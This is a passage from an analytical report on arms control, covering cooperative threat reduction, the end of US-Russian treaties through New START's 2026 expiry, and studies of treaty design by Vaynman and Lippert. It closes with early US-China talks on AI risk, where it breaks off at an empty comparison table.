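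Each government had allowed its rival's engineers to work beside a live nuclear device, a severe case of Coe and Vaynman's transparency-security trade-off. They managed the trade-off by agreeing in advance what equipment the visitors could bring and what it could record. But the experiment took place after the INF Treaty, when relations were improving quickly, so it is better evidence that joint work can solve a technical dispute than that it can survive worsening relations.

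### Dismantling the Soviet arsenal

As the Soviet Union broke up in late 1991, Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar persuaded Congress to let the Pentagon spend up to 400 million dollars on securing and destroying Soviet weapons. START I required the successor states to give up weapons, but they were short of money to do it. Under the Cooperative Threat Reduction programme, the United States supplied cranes, cutting tools, secure rail wagons and contractors. Directors of the American and Russian weapons laboratories, whose scientists had met in 1988, visited each other in early 1992, and their staffs then worked together to guard and count nuclear material better.

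By 2013 the programme's running tally for the former Soviet Union included the following:

| Item | Number |
|---|---|
| Strategic warheads deactivated | more than 7,600 |
| Intercontinental missiles destroyed | more than 900 |
| Missile silos destroyed | nearly 500 |
| Bombers destroyed | 155 |
| Ballistic missile submarines destroyed | 33 |
| Nuclear test tunnels and holes sealed | 194 |

The tally probably overstates the programme's effect, because Russia had promised to destroy many of these weapons anyway and might eventually have paid for the work itself. The help was most valuable in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus, which had sent all the warheads on their soil to Russia by the end of 1996.

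The programme's early years are a weak test of the foundation view, because the old rivalry had almost gone when it started. Its later history is a better test. In 2012 Russia said it would not renew the agreement on the old terms. It could now pay for the work itself, and it disliked being an aid recipient and granting the access that came with American money. A narrower arrangement replaced the programme in 2013. At the end of 2014, after Russia's annexation of Crimea, Moscow ended most of the joint work on guarding nuclear material inside Russia.

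Some cooperation continued through that break. In September 2013 the two governments agreed on a plan to remove Syria's declared chemical weapons, and American and Russian officials kept working together on this difficult task while their governments were imposing sanctions on each other. The last of the declared weapons left Syria in June 2014, three months after the annexation, and the United States neutralised the most dangerous on board a ship with money from Cooperative Threat Reduction. The operation was incomplete because Syria had hidden part of its stock.

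### How ideas and know-how reached the other side

Two political scientists have suggested how joint work might change what rivals can do together. Adler (1992) focuses on ideas. In *The emergence of cooperation*, he argues that an American "epistemic community" made nuclear arms control possible. By this he means a network of experts with a recognised claim to knowledge that governments need, who share beliefs about what causes what and about what would make people better off.

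In Adler's account, nobody had experience of a nuclear war in which both sides had nuclear weapons, so leaders relied on experts' theories and models to judge how one might begin. Scientists and strategists who disagreed about much else united around arms control against its opponents. The US government then based its negotiations with Moscow on their ideas, which spread to Soviet experts and officials and became a shared rule in the ABM Treaty of 1972. Adler uses the example to argue against theories that explain international change mainly by shifts in power.

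Johnson put the idea to Kosygin in a letter in January 1967. If he gave in to pressure to build missile defences and more offensive weapons, he wrote, the Soviet Union would feel compelled to answer, and both would bear "colossal costs without substantially enhancing the security of our own peoples" (quoted by the nuclear policy scholar George Perkovich in *No Losers*). When the two men met that June, Kosygin rejected the suggestion that defences could be the problem, but five years later his government signed a treaty that banned nationwide defences.

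The change fits Adler's account, but it does not prove that Soviet leaders shared the American theory. Detinov, the Soviet general whose testimony Dodge cites, remembered the American proposal as a welcome chance to spend more on missiles. A government can adopt a rival's vocabulary and accept its terms because the terms suit it. Soviet scientists may have been persuaded by the theory while the generals wanted more money for missiles. Adler's mechanism best explains why the two sides could discuss the same treaty at all, given that most Americans in the 1950s would not have understood the case for leaving their own cities undefended.

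The other explanation is about practical knowledge. In the early 1960s the United States began fitting its nuclear weapons with permissive action links (PALs), coded locks meant to stop anyone from setting off a weapon without authority. An unauthorised Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too, so US officials described the idea openly and hoped Moscow would copy it. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) argues that a state may want its competitors to be safer for the sake of its own safety.

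Helping someone build a good lock is harder than describing the idea of one, because much engineering skill is tacit knowledge, which people learn by working together and cannot fully write down. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding's 2024 article *Keep Your Enemies Safer* examines this problem. Asia Experts Forum's *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology* quotes his finding that robust technical cooperation is "crucial to building the trust" scientists need before they will share such knowledge. Visiting experts might learn how to defeat a lock, and the recipient might suspect that the help contains a trap. Scientists who already know each other can judge these dangers better and agree on what to leave out.

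Ding's argument helps explain why the laboratories could start work so quickly in 1992, since some of their staff had already met through the Joint Verification Experiment. It supports the foundation view's claim that one piece of joint work makes the next easier. But the Soviet collapse was also a powerful reason to cooperate, and American money would have made much of the work possible even if the staff had never met. The earlier contacts were useful, but they may not have been necessary.

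### The treaties end, 2002–2026

Almost all the treaties that had surrounded this joint work ended within 24 years:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 2002 | The United States leaves the ABM Treaty. Russia declares itself free of START II, a 1993 treaty that had never entered into force |
| December 2007 | Russia suspends its part in the treaty on conventional forces in Europe, which it formally leaves in 2023 |
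| August 2019 | The United States leaves the INF Treaty, after accusing Russia of deploying a banned cruise missile |
| March 2020 | The pandemic halts inspections under New START, the 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons |
| November 2020 | The United States leaves the Open Skies Treaty on unarmed observation flights. Russia leaves a year later |
| February 2023 | Russia suspends its part in New START |
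| 5 February 2026 | New START expires |

Perkovich notes that Russia has tended to cheat on agreements while the United States has tended to withdraw from them. He adds that cheating can be a sign of a real problem. If the military balance has shifted a lot since a treaty was signed, the side the treaty now hurts will look for a way out, and he thinks Russia may have seen the INF Treaty this way. That doesn't excuse the cheating, because Russia could have given notice and left openly.

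Both the ABM and INF treaties had commissions for settling doubts about compliance. The Soviet Union eventually gave up the Krasnoyarsk radar that the United States had complained about. The INF commission met in 2016 and 2017 over US complaints about a Russian cruise missile but resolved nothing. The procedures were similar, but Gorbachev cared more about better relations with the United States than about the radar, while President Vladimir Putin did not put relations ahead of the missile. A commission can help when governments want to settle a dispute, but it seems to do little otherwise.

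Joint work under New START stopped well before the treaty's limits ended. *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that inspections stopped in 2020 and never resumed. In February 2023 Putin said Russia could not admit American inspectors to its nuclear sites while Washington and its allies openly sought Russia's defeat in Ukraine. Russia also stopped exchanging data. Yet both governments said they were keeping to the treaty's limits, which allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads.

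The numerical limits, which needed no contact between the two sides, outlasted the inspections and data exchanges that were supposed to hold the relationship together. The foundation view would predict the opposite, and the repeated game explains the result better. Each side could still watch the other's missiles and submarines by satellite, and could have added warheads if it had caught the other adding them. But neither could count the warheads inside a missile by satellite, so confidence in the limits presumably fell each year after inspections stopped.

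### What had replaced New START by December 2026

No treaty replaced New START. Putin had offered in 2025 to keep to its limits for another year if the United States did the same. President Trump called the treaty a "bad deal" and asked for a new one. His under secretary of state for arms control, Thomas DiNanno, said an extension would not have helped the United States even if the law had allowed it. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reports that DiNanno objected to the treaty because it left out Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons and did nothing about China's growing arsenal.

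The news site Axios reported that American and Russian negotiators in Abu Dhabi had discussed an informal arrangement to observe the limits for at least six more months. Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026) reports that the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, replied that only a formal extension was conceivable, though he said both sides wanted talks soon. Within a week, Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov told the Russian parliament that Russia would stay within the expired limits as long as the United States did, according to CBS News' *Russia says again that it will stick to limits on nuclear weapons* (2026). This pledge does not provide for inspections, and Moscow can drop it at any time.

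The talks did not begin soon. In August the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that Washington had refused to discuss the Russian offer because it wanted a better agreement that included China (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). In late September Peskov said negotiations should have started "yesterday", according to DeCamp, who cited Reuters and the Russian agency TASS (*Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026).

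On 19 November, Trump, Putin and Chinese president Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. They announced a three-way dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, and repeated Reagan and Gorbachev's statement that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) points out that their announcement set out no steps towards limits or towards managing the risks. It is closer in form to the 1973 agreement on preventing nuclear war than to the 1972 naval rules. The one hint of movement was that Xi did not repeat China's usual condition that the United States and Russia must first make deep cuts in their arsenals.

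The reaction to the treaty's end gives some support to both views. Russia tried to save part of the agreement and the United States said it wanted a broader replacement, which largely fits the foundation view. But each proposal also served the interests of the country that made it. The United States can quickly add more warheads to its existing missiles than Russia can, so a freeze would have helped Russia, while the United States wanted to be free to respond to China.

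### The channels that stayed open

Several lower-profile arrangements outlasted the treaties. The United States and Russia still carry out a range of risk-reduction measures from the Cold War, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility*. These include the nuclear risk reduction centres in Washington and Moscow, which opened in 1988 and work around the clock. On 11 September 2001, the American centre told Moscow that the alert of US forces was not aimed at Russia.

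Under a 1988 agreement, the United States and Russia also notify each other before launching long-range ballistic missiles. In August 2026 the United States and forty other states called for at least 24 hours' notice of all such launches and of space rocket launches. The Russian foreign ministry dismissed the appeal as legally unsound, but added that Russia already sent such notices to the United States on a mutual basis. The state broadcaster RT reported the ministry's response in *В МИД России назвали несостоятельным призыв США уведомлять о пусках ракет* (2026). The European Council on Foreign Relations, which has no reason to favour Moscow, also describes the arrangement as in effect.

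Military contacts have been less steady. The Russian news site Lenta.ru traces the interruptions in *Возобновление контактов Пентагона и Минобороны России* (2026). In April 2017 Russia announced it was closing the communication line used to keep American and Russian aircraft apart over Syria, because the United States had fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian air base. High-level contacts broke off in late 2021. On 1 March 2022, days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the two militaries opened an emergency line to prevent accidents. Later that month the Pentagon complained that Russia's defence minister and chief of the General Staff would not take calls from their American counterparts.

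The United States and Russia kept their emergency line open while their high-level military talks were suspended, according to Telegraph India's *US and Russia agree to resume high-level military dialogue*. On 5 February 2026, the day New START expired, they agreed to resume the talks. Russian Deputy Foreign Minister Alexander Grushko says in RT's *Грушко подтвердил наличие канала экстренной связи России и НАТО* (2026) that Russia's emergency channel with NATO works and that both sides use it when they need to.

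### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have had many years of contact but very few agreements to support it. Hecker, who directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory from 1986 to 1997, recalls in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026) that scientific cooperation began with the political opening of the early 1970s and soon extended to nuclear science, nuclear power and civil nuclear safety. In the mid-1990s, the American laboratories also began working with their Chinese counterparts on guarding nuclear material. That work stopped in 1999 after a congressional committee accused China of stealing American weapon designs. Whatever the scientists thought of each other, it would then have been very hard to defend in Washington an exchange on technology like permissive action links (PALs), which prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons.

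The United States and China began with a weaker agreement at sea than the Americans and Soviets had. Their Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998 committed them to meet and discuss safety but contained no rules of conduct. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft near Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the American crew of 24 for eleven days. Officers met under the agreement later that year, but it had given the pilots and the two governments no procedure to follow on the day of the collision. The defence ministries did not add rules for encounters at sea and in the air until 2014 and 2015, and those rules are not binding.

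In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its territory. China responded by cancelling the maritime consultations, a planned call between senior commanders and annual talks on defence policy. Xi agreed to restore military contacts when he met President Biden in November 2023. That same month the two governments held talks on nuclear arms control, but China declined another round because of American arms sales to Taiwan, the Arms Control Association reports. Command-level military contacts resumed in September 2026 after a gap of two years, the Ukrainian defence news site Militarnyi reports in *USA and China Resumed Command-Level Military Contacts After Two-Year Hiatus*.

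Unofficial contact has been steadier. In 2016 the two countries jointly opened a nuclear security training centre outside Beijing. Rivalry has since derailed official work there, but experts from both countries met at the centre in July 2026, according to NTI (2026), an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. In November a group that included former senior American officials went to Beijing to discuss how to prevent accidental or unauthorised nuclear use, according to a later NTI report (2026). Such meetings cannot commit either government to anything, but they keep people acquainted, which Ding argues is necessary for later cooperation.

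### Why some channels last

A government that is angry with a rival has most reason to cut the contacts that matter more to the rival than to itself. Suppose a channel is worth 2 units a month to one side and 6 to the other. If the first side shuts it for three months, it loses 6 units and its rival loses 18, which might win a concession. If the channel is worth 4 units a month to each, shutting it hurts both equally and is a poor threat.

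Launch notices benefit both sides almost equally. A state that doesn't announce a missile test risks having it mistaken for an attack, so it has little to gain by withholding the warning. China seems to recognize this. It has refused to join a new notification agreement with the United States, but it voluntarily warned Washington before missile tests into the Pacific in 2024 and 2026, as the European Council on Foreign Relations notes.

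Military talks between the United States and China are much less equal. American ships and aircraft patrol near China's coast, while Chinese forces rarely operate near California. Chinese officials have long said that the patrols themselves are the danger, and that rules that make them safer also make them easier to continue. By 1972, in contrast, the Soviet navy had begun to sail all over the world and met American ships far from home, so both sides needed the rules in much the same way. Weisiger's point about the hotline to Beijing also applies to military talks with China, because American eagerness for them makes cutting them off more useful to China.

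Visibility also matters, because when a defence minister refuses a call, newspapers report it the same day, and audiences at home and abroad see how angry the government is. Hardly anyone would notice if duty officers in a risk reduction centre stopped sending routine messages. This helps explain why Russian commanders ignored American calls in March 2022 while the emergency line stayed open. The Syrian line of 2017 fits this explanation less well, because it was low-level and practical, yet Russia publicly closed it. But American pilots had more to lose over Syria, where Russia had advanced air defences, so threatening to close the line gave Russia leverage. The Pentagon said some contact about Syria continued even then.

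Third, inspections are fragile because they reveal more than notifications do. Putin's objection to American visits in 2023 may have been partly a pretext, but a state at war has good reason to keep its enemy's supporters away from its bases.

These explanations come from a small number of channels, and they raise a problem for the view that arms control is a foundation for cooperation. The arrangements that lasted best mostly required very little of either side. Launch notices removed no missiles, and either side could still use an emergency line to make a threat. The work in the laboratories and at the silos changed the most, but it depended on Russia's weakness and a period of goodwill, and it stopped when both had passed. The Incidents at Sea Agreement is the best counterexample, because it restricted what armed crews could do during the Cold War and kept officers from both navies meeting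 almost every year through some of the worst of it.

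## How does the purpose of an agreement change its terms?

The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 worked better than the grander agreement of 1973 partly because it gave naval crews definite rules and officers a reason to meet every year. Negotiators choose such terms with a purpose in mind, so the three views of arms control should lead to different treaties.

### What each view would put in the text

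Suppose two rivals want to limit their long-range missiles. A negotiator who thinks the treaty should end their competition would want it to cover many kinds of weapons, because the two sides may race to build any that are left out, as happened with cruisers after 1922. The treaty would have no expiry date and would be hard to amend or leave, since an easy exit keeps both sides planning for the treaty's failure. Inspectors would do most of their work while the weapons were being destroyed, and a joint commission could close once it had supervised the destruction. This negotiator would also tie the treaty to a settlement of the political dispute. In a review of the INF Treaty's legacy, Carnegie Endowment (2007) quotes a similar argument that limits on weapons will do little lasting good unless the two sides also settle their quarrels over human rights and regional conflicts.

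A negotiator who expects the rivalry to continue, and wants the treaty to support further joint work, would start with a narrow limit that both sides can check. The negotiator would keep the treaty separate from other disputes, so that a quarrel over a regional war did not stop inspections. Because a known end date weakens restraint, the treaty would either run indefinitely with regular reviews or have a fixed term, with talks on a successor under way well before it expired. Inspections would last as long as the treaty, within the limits set by the transparency-security trade-off. A standing commission would meet on fixed dates, even when neither side had a complaint, and could discuss new weapons and adjust technical rules without sending the treaty back to legislatures.

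This negotiator would also want a way to punish cheating without ending the agreement. *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* (Egel and Vaynman 2021) points out that the usual punishment is to leave, which ends the agreement as well as the cheater's benefits from it. The paper cites the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran as an improvement, because the other parties could bring back sanctions without leaving and lift them again if Iran complied.

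A negotiator seeking advantage would limit what the rival does well and leave out what their own country does well. If their country had better engineers, they would cap numbers but not quality. The treaty would last as long as their country needed to delay a contest, and it would allow withdrawal at short notice without having to convince anyone that the reason was good. They would want to inspect the rival's factories without opening their own, and if their country had better satellites, they might prefer no inspections at all. They would want a commission to handle complaints, but not to discuss new weapons that might be their own country's. They would link the treaty to other disputes whenever the rival wanted the treaty more than they did.

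### What five treaties provide

Each of these negotiators would have to bargain with a counterpart who might have a different purpose. The table compares the terms of five treaties.

| | Washington, 1922 | SALT I Interim Agreement, 1972 | ABM, 1972 | INF, 1987 | New START, 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Duration** | To the end of 1936, and after that until two years after any party gives notice | Five years, unless a fuller agreement replaces it sooner | Unlimited | Unlimited | Ten years, with an extension of up to five |
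| **Review and amendment** | Conference after eight years on new technology, or earlier if a party thinks its security has changed | No review, but a promise to keep negotiating | Review every five years, amendment by agreement | No scheduled review, amendment by agreement | No scheduled review, amendment by agreement; the commission can change technical rules |
| **Inspections** | None; governments report new ships | None; each side uses its own satellites, and neither may interfere with the other's | None; same rule on satellites | For 13 years: up to 20 short-notice visits a year at first, later 15, then 10, plus a resident team at one site in each country | Up to 18 a year for the life of the treaty |
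| **Consultative body** | None | The ABM Treaty's commission | Standing Consultative Commission | Special Verification Commission, which meets on request | Bilateral Consultative Commission, which meets at least twice a year unless the parties agree otherwise |
| **Notice of withdrawal** | Two years, ending the treaty for everyone | Six months | Six months | Six months | Three months |

The Washington treaty mixes the ending and foundation views, because it stopped one competition for a decade and provided for a later meeting. The two years' notice required for withdrawal suited battleships, because no navy could finish a new one in that time, and the others could start their own before the departing state gained much. Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, two days before the last date on which it could end the treaty in 1936. A party could also suspend most of its obligations during a war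 that affected its naval defence. Under the foundation view, the treaty's main weakness is the lack of a permanent body, which left compliance questions to ordinary diplomacy between conferences. The tonnage ratios and the ban on new Pacific fortifications came from bargaining over advantage.

The Interim Agreement was meant to last until a second treaty replaced it. The parties promised to continue negotiating about offensive weapons, and when its five-year term ended in October 1977, both governments said they would keep to the limits while they worked on that treaty. The fixed end date did little harm because both sides expected a successor. These terms fit the foundation view, although the freeze on numbers also allowed the competition in weapon quality that Laird wanted.

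Of the five, the ABM Treaty had the commission with the widest remit. It could consider compliance, accidental interference with satellites, changes in the strategic situation and proposals for further limits. According to Egel and Vaynman, bilateral arms control agreements have generally included such commissions since. But the American delegation also declared in May 1972 that the United States might have grounds to withdraw if the two sides did not agree on fuller limits for offensive weapons within five years. This tied the treaty to another negotiation, as a government seeking advantage would want. The six-month exit and the freedom to do research also suited such a government, so the text reflects the Nixon administration's mixed motives.

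The INF Treaty comes closest to treating arms control as an end to competition, though only for one class of weapon. The United States and the Soviet Union finished destroying their missiles within three years of the treaty's entry into force, according to Brookings (2016). Inspections continued for another ten years and ended in 2001, but the ban had no end date. Letting inspections end was reasonable if the drafters expected the danger of cheating to fade. When the United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 of breaking the treaty, neither country had had the right to inspect the other under it for thirteen years. The treaty's commission also had no regular meetings, so a member country had to request one.

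New START is closer to the view of arms control as a basis for cooperation. It provided for inspections throughout its life, although they stopped in 2020. Its commission had scheduled meetings, and either party could ask it to consider a new kind of strategic weapon. The treaty mentioned missile defence in its preamble but hardly limited it, which kept the treaty mostly separate from that dispute. Russia partly restored the link at the signing by stating that the treaty could last only if American defences did not grow enough to threaten Russian forces. The treaty's limited term and short notice period for withdrawal are harder to reconcile with a wish for lasting cooperation. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, although the treaty had no provision for suspension.

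### Vaynman: uncertainty as an opportunity

In *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), the political scientist Jane Vaynman asks why states sometimes accept intrusive inspections, sometimes settle for self-reporting and most often do neither. She argues that how much monitoring they agree to depends on what their governments believe about each other. In her account, political volatility inside a state, such as a change of leadership or widespread unrest, makes its rivals less sure of what it will do, and this uncertainty can make an agreement worthwhile.

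Rival states can arrive at a formal arms control agreement in two ways. States that already expect each other to show restraint may rely on informal understandings, because monitoring is expensive and exposes secrets. If one of them becomes less predictable, the other hedges by asking for a written agreement with light monitoring. States that expect deception normally sign nothing. If upheaval gives one of them reason to think its rival might cooperate, it may risk an agreement, but only with intensive monitoring.

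In an invented example, a government gains 10 if its rival honours an agreement. If the rival cheats, the government loses 12 without monitoring, 6 with regular reports, which give it some warning, and nothing with inspections, which catch the cheating in time. Whether or not the rival cheats, reports reduce the government's payoff by 1 and inspections reduce it by 3, which includes the harm from the secrets they expose. If *p* is the chance that the rival will cheat, an informal understanding is worth 10 − 22*p*, an agreement with reports 9 − 16*p*, and an agreement with inspections 7 − 10*p*. Having no agreement is worth zero.

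| Chance that the rival cheats | Informal understanding | Agreement with reports | Agreement with inspections | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.8 | 7.4 | 6.0 | Informal understanding |
| 30% | 3.4 | 4.2 | 4.0 | Reports |
| 60% | −3.2 | −0.6 | 1.0 | Inspections |
| 90% | −9.8 | −5.4 | −2.0 | No agreement |

A government is hedging when its estimate of the chance that its rival will cheat rises from 10 to 30 per cent. When the estimate falls from 90 to 60 per cent, the government is taking a risk, and it still thinks the rival will probably cheat. Vaynman stresses that uncertainty is greatest at 50 per cent, and that a government can move towards that figure without deciding that its enemy has become a friend. The example leaves out the rival's choice whether to admit inspectors, and also that monitoring deters some cheating as well as revealing it.

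To test the argument, Vaynman collected about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, slightly more than the number of wars between states. Her broad definition includes terms that victors imposed on defeated enemies. She measured volatility in two ways, by changes of cabinet or chief executive and by demonstrations, riots and strikes. One set of statistical models estimates how each kind of volatility affects the chance that a pair of states will sign an agreement. Another ranks outcomes by their level of monitoring, which allows volatility to affect agreements with light and intensive monitoring differently.

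Her results support both paths. In the dissertation from which the book grew, Vaynman (2014) used data from 1816 to 2007 and found that, controlling for other causes, each kind of volatility made an agreement more likely. Volatility led to lightly monitored agreements between states that had been fairly cooperative and to intrusively monitored ones between states that had been highly competitive.

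Vaynman's main example of risk-taking is the INF Treaty. On 10 September 1987, President Reagan's advisers brought him a list of unsettled treaty questions, starting with how much verification to require. They disagreed about whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate. Gorbachev's advisers had been studying Reagan in a similar way since late 1986, when the Iran-Contra scandal over secret arms sales and a Republican defeat in the midterm elections had weakened him. Vaynman thinks these doubts probably made the treaty possible.

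A new leader can change both what a state wants and what its rivals believe about it, which makes the two effects hard to separate. Gorbachev's arrival did both, and the earlier comparison of Soviet leaders suggested that his own preferences mattered a great deal. The Soviet Union had also changed leaders in 1982 and 1984, but neither change produced a treaty, so a new leader was evidently not enough. The leader also had to behave differently enough to make Washington doubt its old assumptions. Vaynman discusses how the earlier successions differed from Gorbachev's, and tests her account against explanations based on relative power, learning from earlier talks and deliberate reassurance.

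Her theory only partly explains the inspections. It explains why American officials would not sign without intrusive verification. But the National Security Archive (2019), which published declassified records from both sides, reports proposals in 1987 for even more intrusive inspections, and says that most of the ambitious proposals came from Moscow. By then, American officials' worries about protecting their own secrets were also limiting inspections, so the final terms reflect more than Washington's distrust of the Soviet Union.

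Vaynman's other cases include India and Pakistan, which signed the Lahore Declaration in February 1999, after relations had improved modestly and both countries had changed governments. She treats the declaration as a hedge. An accompanying memorandum provided for advance notice of missile tests but not inspections. Within months, the two countries were fighting in the Kargil district of Kashmir. Her cases of intensive monitoring include the 1979 peace treaty between Egypt and Israel and the 2015 Iran nuclear deal.

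If she is right, the modest, routine monitoring that the foundation view prefers suits rivals that already cooperate a little. States that expect deception would need inspections from the start, unless satellites could verify compliance or the promised restraint was too small to be worth cheating on.

### Lippert: which terms last?

William Lippert's *Conventional arms control agreements in Europe* examines which features successful agreements share. Its 22 cases, from the settlements after the First World War to the Minsk agreements on eastern Ukraine, all contain legally binding limits between rivals. Lippert scored each agreement's success from 0 to 1, based on how long it lasted, whether the parties still carry it out, and whether they went to war and why. Thirteen agreements scored 1 and four scored 0, while the Washington treaty scored 0.4 and the INF Treaty 0.6.

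He then recorded whether each agreement set national limits on forces or equipment, demilitarised a particular area, involved a rivalry between great powers, or delegated its execution to a third party. Counting his scores gives this picture:

| Feature of the agreement | Agreements with it | Fully successful | Agreements without it | Fully successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National limits | 9 | 3 | 13 | 10 |
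| Substantial delegation | 10 | 8 | 12 | 5 |
| Great-power rivalry | 15 | 8 | 7 | 5 |

National limits have the worst record. Lippert explains that no agreement can cover every military capability, so states move resources into those left out, and that fixed limits are hard to adapt when alliances change. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe set limits for two alliances, but one soon dissolved and several of its members joined the other.

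One combination that Lippert associates with failure is national limits between great-power rivals, with no delegation and no demilitarised area. The London naval treaties of the 1930s (failure score 1), the Anglo-German naval agreement of 1935 (1), the INF Treaty (0.4) and the 1990 conventional forces treaty (0.6) all share it. Their average score of 0.75 is high enough for the combination to count as a path to failure under the method. The INF Treaty is therefore on that path even though Lippert rates it more of a success than a failure.

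Great-power rivalry alone does not determine whether an agreement succeeds. Rivals kept several agreements on particular places, including the Åland Islands in the Baltic and the Turkish Straits, without delegating much to anyone. The study's analysis did not confirm the expectation that delegation combined with great-power rivalry would lead to success. The agreements on Kosovo, Georgia and Minsk have the same scores for all four features, yet the study counts the first two as successes and the third as a failure. It suggests that Russia considered Ukraine too important to accept any loss of influence there.

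This scoring favours agreements that require little. A state gives up almost nothing by leaving a remote island unfortified for a century, while the INF Treaty removed thousands of missiles in three years and then lasted until 2019. Lippert also acknowledges that the settlements after the Second World War succeeded mostly for reasons other than their arms limits. And rivals probably write national limits when their competition is most serious, so the limits may be blamed for the rivalry.

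His result on delegation also doesn't show whether it helps rivals to keep meeting each other in the commissions that the foundation view relies on. He uses "delegation" to mean giving real authority to third parties, such as the international monitors in Ukraine, and he gives the INF Treaty a zero for it.

### Do bargaining and technology explain the terms better?

A sceptic could explain much of the treaty table without mentioning purposes. Inspectors appear only from 1987 because outsiders could already count the warships covered in 1922 and the launchers covered in 1972, but could not count the mobile missiles covered in 1987. Uppsala University (2026) finds a partial pattern across arms control of stricter oversight for more dangerous weapons. Numerical limits, such as the ten-to-six ratio, mostly reflect what each side could get in negotiations.

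Some terms may be little more than drafting habit. All four treaties from 1972 onwards let a party leave if "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its "supreme interests". The phrase comes from the test ban treaty of 1963, and lawyers have used it ever since, whatever the treaty's purpose, so an exit clause is poor evidence of what the parties wanted.

The two agreements of May 1972 are a useful test of purpose because the same governments signed them on the same day and relied on the same satellites to verify them. The ban on nationwide missile defences had no end date, while the freeze on launchers lasted five years. Purpose explains part of this difference, since the two sides meant the ban to last but saw the freeze as a first stage. Bargaining also mattered. The freeze let the Soviet Union have more launchers, which Washington would have found much harder to accept permanently. Later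 that year, Congress asked that any future treaty give the United States equal limits.

The 2002 Moscow Treaty is harder to explain by technology alone. Inspectors were already at work under START I, and satellites had improved for thirty years. Yet the new treaty had no inspections, and its limit on warheads took effect only on 31 December 2012, the day the treaty was due to expire. Either party could leave on three months' notice without giving a reason. President George W. Bush had been willing to make the cuts without a treaty, while Putin wanted something in writing. The existing inspections made new ones less urgent, and Russia was too weak to insist on stricter terms. But the terms also suited an American government that no longer wanted to treat Russia as a rival.

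Technology also depends partly on what governments want. American engineers designed the scanner for the Soviet missile factory because the negotiators needed it. Egel and Vaynman add that in the mid-1980s the Soviet leadership changed its judgement of how much secrecy it needed, a change that had more to do with politics than with equipment.

An agreement's purpose probably most affects the terms that need no equipment and give neither side much advantage, such as how often a commission meets, what it may discuss and whether the parties must negotiate a successor. In 1987, Washington and Moscow could have scheduled regular meetings of the INF commission at almost no cost, but they chose to have it meet only on request.

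## What have the United States and China agreed on AI?

By the end of November 2026 the United States and China had agreed to hold talks on artificial intelligence and to set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. They had also declared that people should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and an American official said they had reached a similar understanding about other military decisions. Neither government had agreed to give up, cap or slow anything. They had signed no treaty on AI, so there are no terms on duration, inspection or withdrawal to compare with those of the ABM or INF treaties. The record consists mostly of summit summaries, press briefings and one television interview.

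### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 that their governments should talk about AI, and officials met in Geneva in May 2024. Sullivan (2026), who was Biden's national security adviser at the time, calls this the first meeting of its kind in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*. He says it produced no significant results, though the two sides identified areas of risk that needed more work. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI and the Chinese about American restrictions on technology, which the two governments still argue about.

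In November 2024 Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". According to Sullivan, that sentence took more than a year to negotiate. Chinese officials were suspicious of American proposals for reducing risk, and Russia had opposed similar wording in international bodies, so China had to depart from Russia's position to accept it.

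Sullivan has an obvious interest in the statement seeming important, and it committed neither side to much. The United States had already made human control of nuclear use its policy in 2022. Both countries remained free to use AI to detect an attack or to advise the person who decides, and neither gained a way to check on the other. But it was their first substantive joint statement on the security risks of AI, and China agreed to it during a sharp rivalry. In January 2026 Sullivan was still urging the two governments to follow it up with regular senior talks.

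### Talks resume inside the trade negotiations

AI returned to the agenda when President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, and the two governments decided to open a new dialogue on it. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, said the visit had helped bring AI into "a more pragmatic framework for bilateral strategic dialogue". *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, written by specialists for Stanford's DigiChina project, was less sure how much the new channels would achieve.

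The first exchange took place in September, during the eighth round of trade consultations between the two countries and a few days before Xi's state visit to Washington. He Yadong, a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry, announced it on 24 September. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reports his announcement but gives no details of who discussed AI or what they said. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent used the consultations to press for an incident channel.

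Putting AI into the trade talks was convenient because the officials involved already met often and reported to the two presidents. But a negotiator who wanted lasting cooperation would keep AI separate from other disputes, and trade is one of the two countries' largest. Their trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. If the truce collapses, the AI talks may stop too.

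### Two accounts of the September summit

Xi's visit ended on Friday 25 September. Late that night the White House published a fact sheet on the results, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the next day China's foreign ministry published its own list, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American wording on AI, and the Indian newspaper Mint reports the Chinese version.

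| | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
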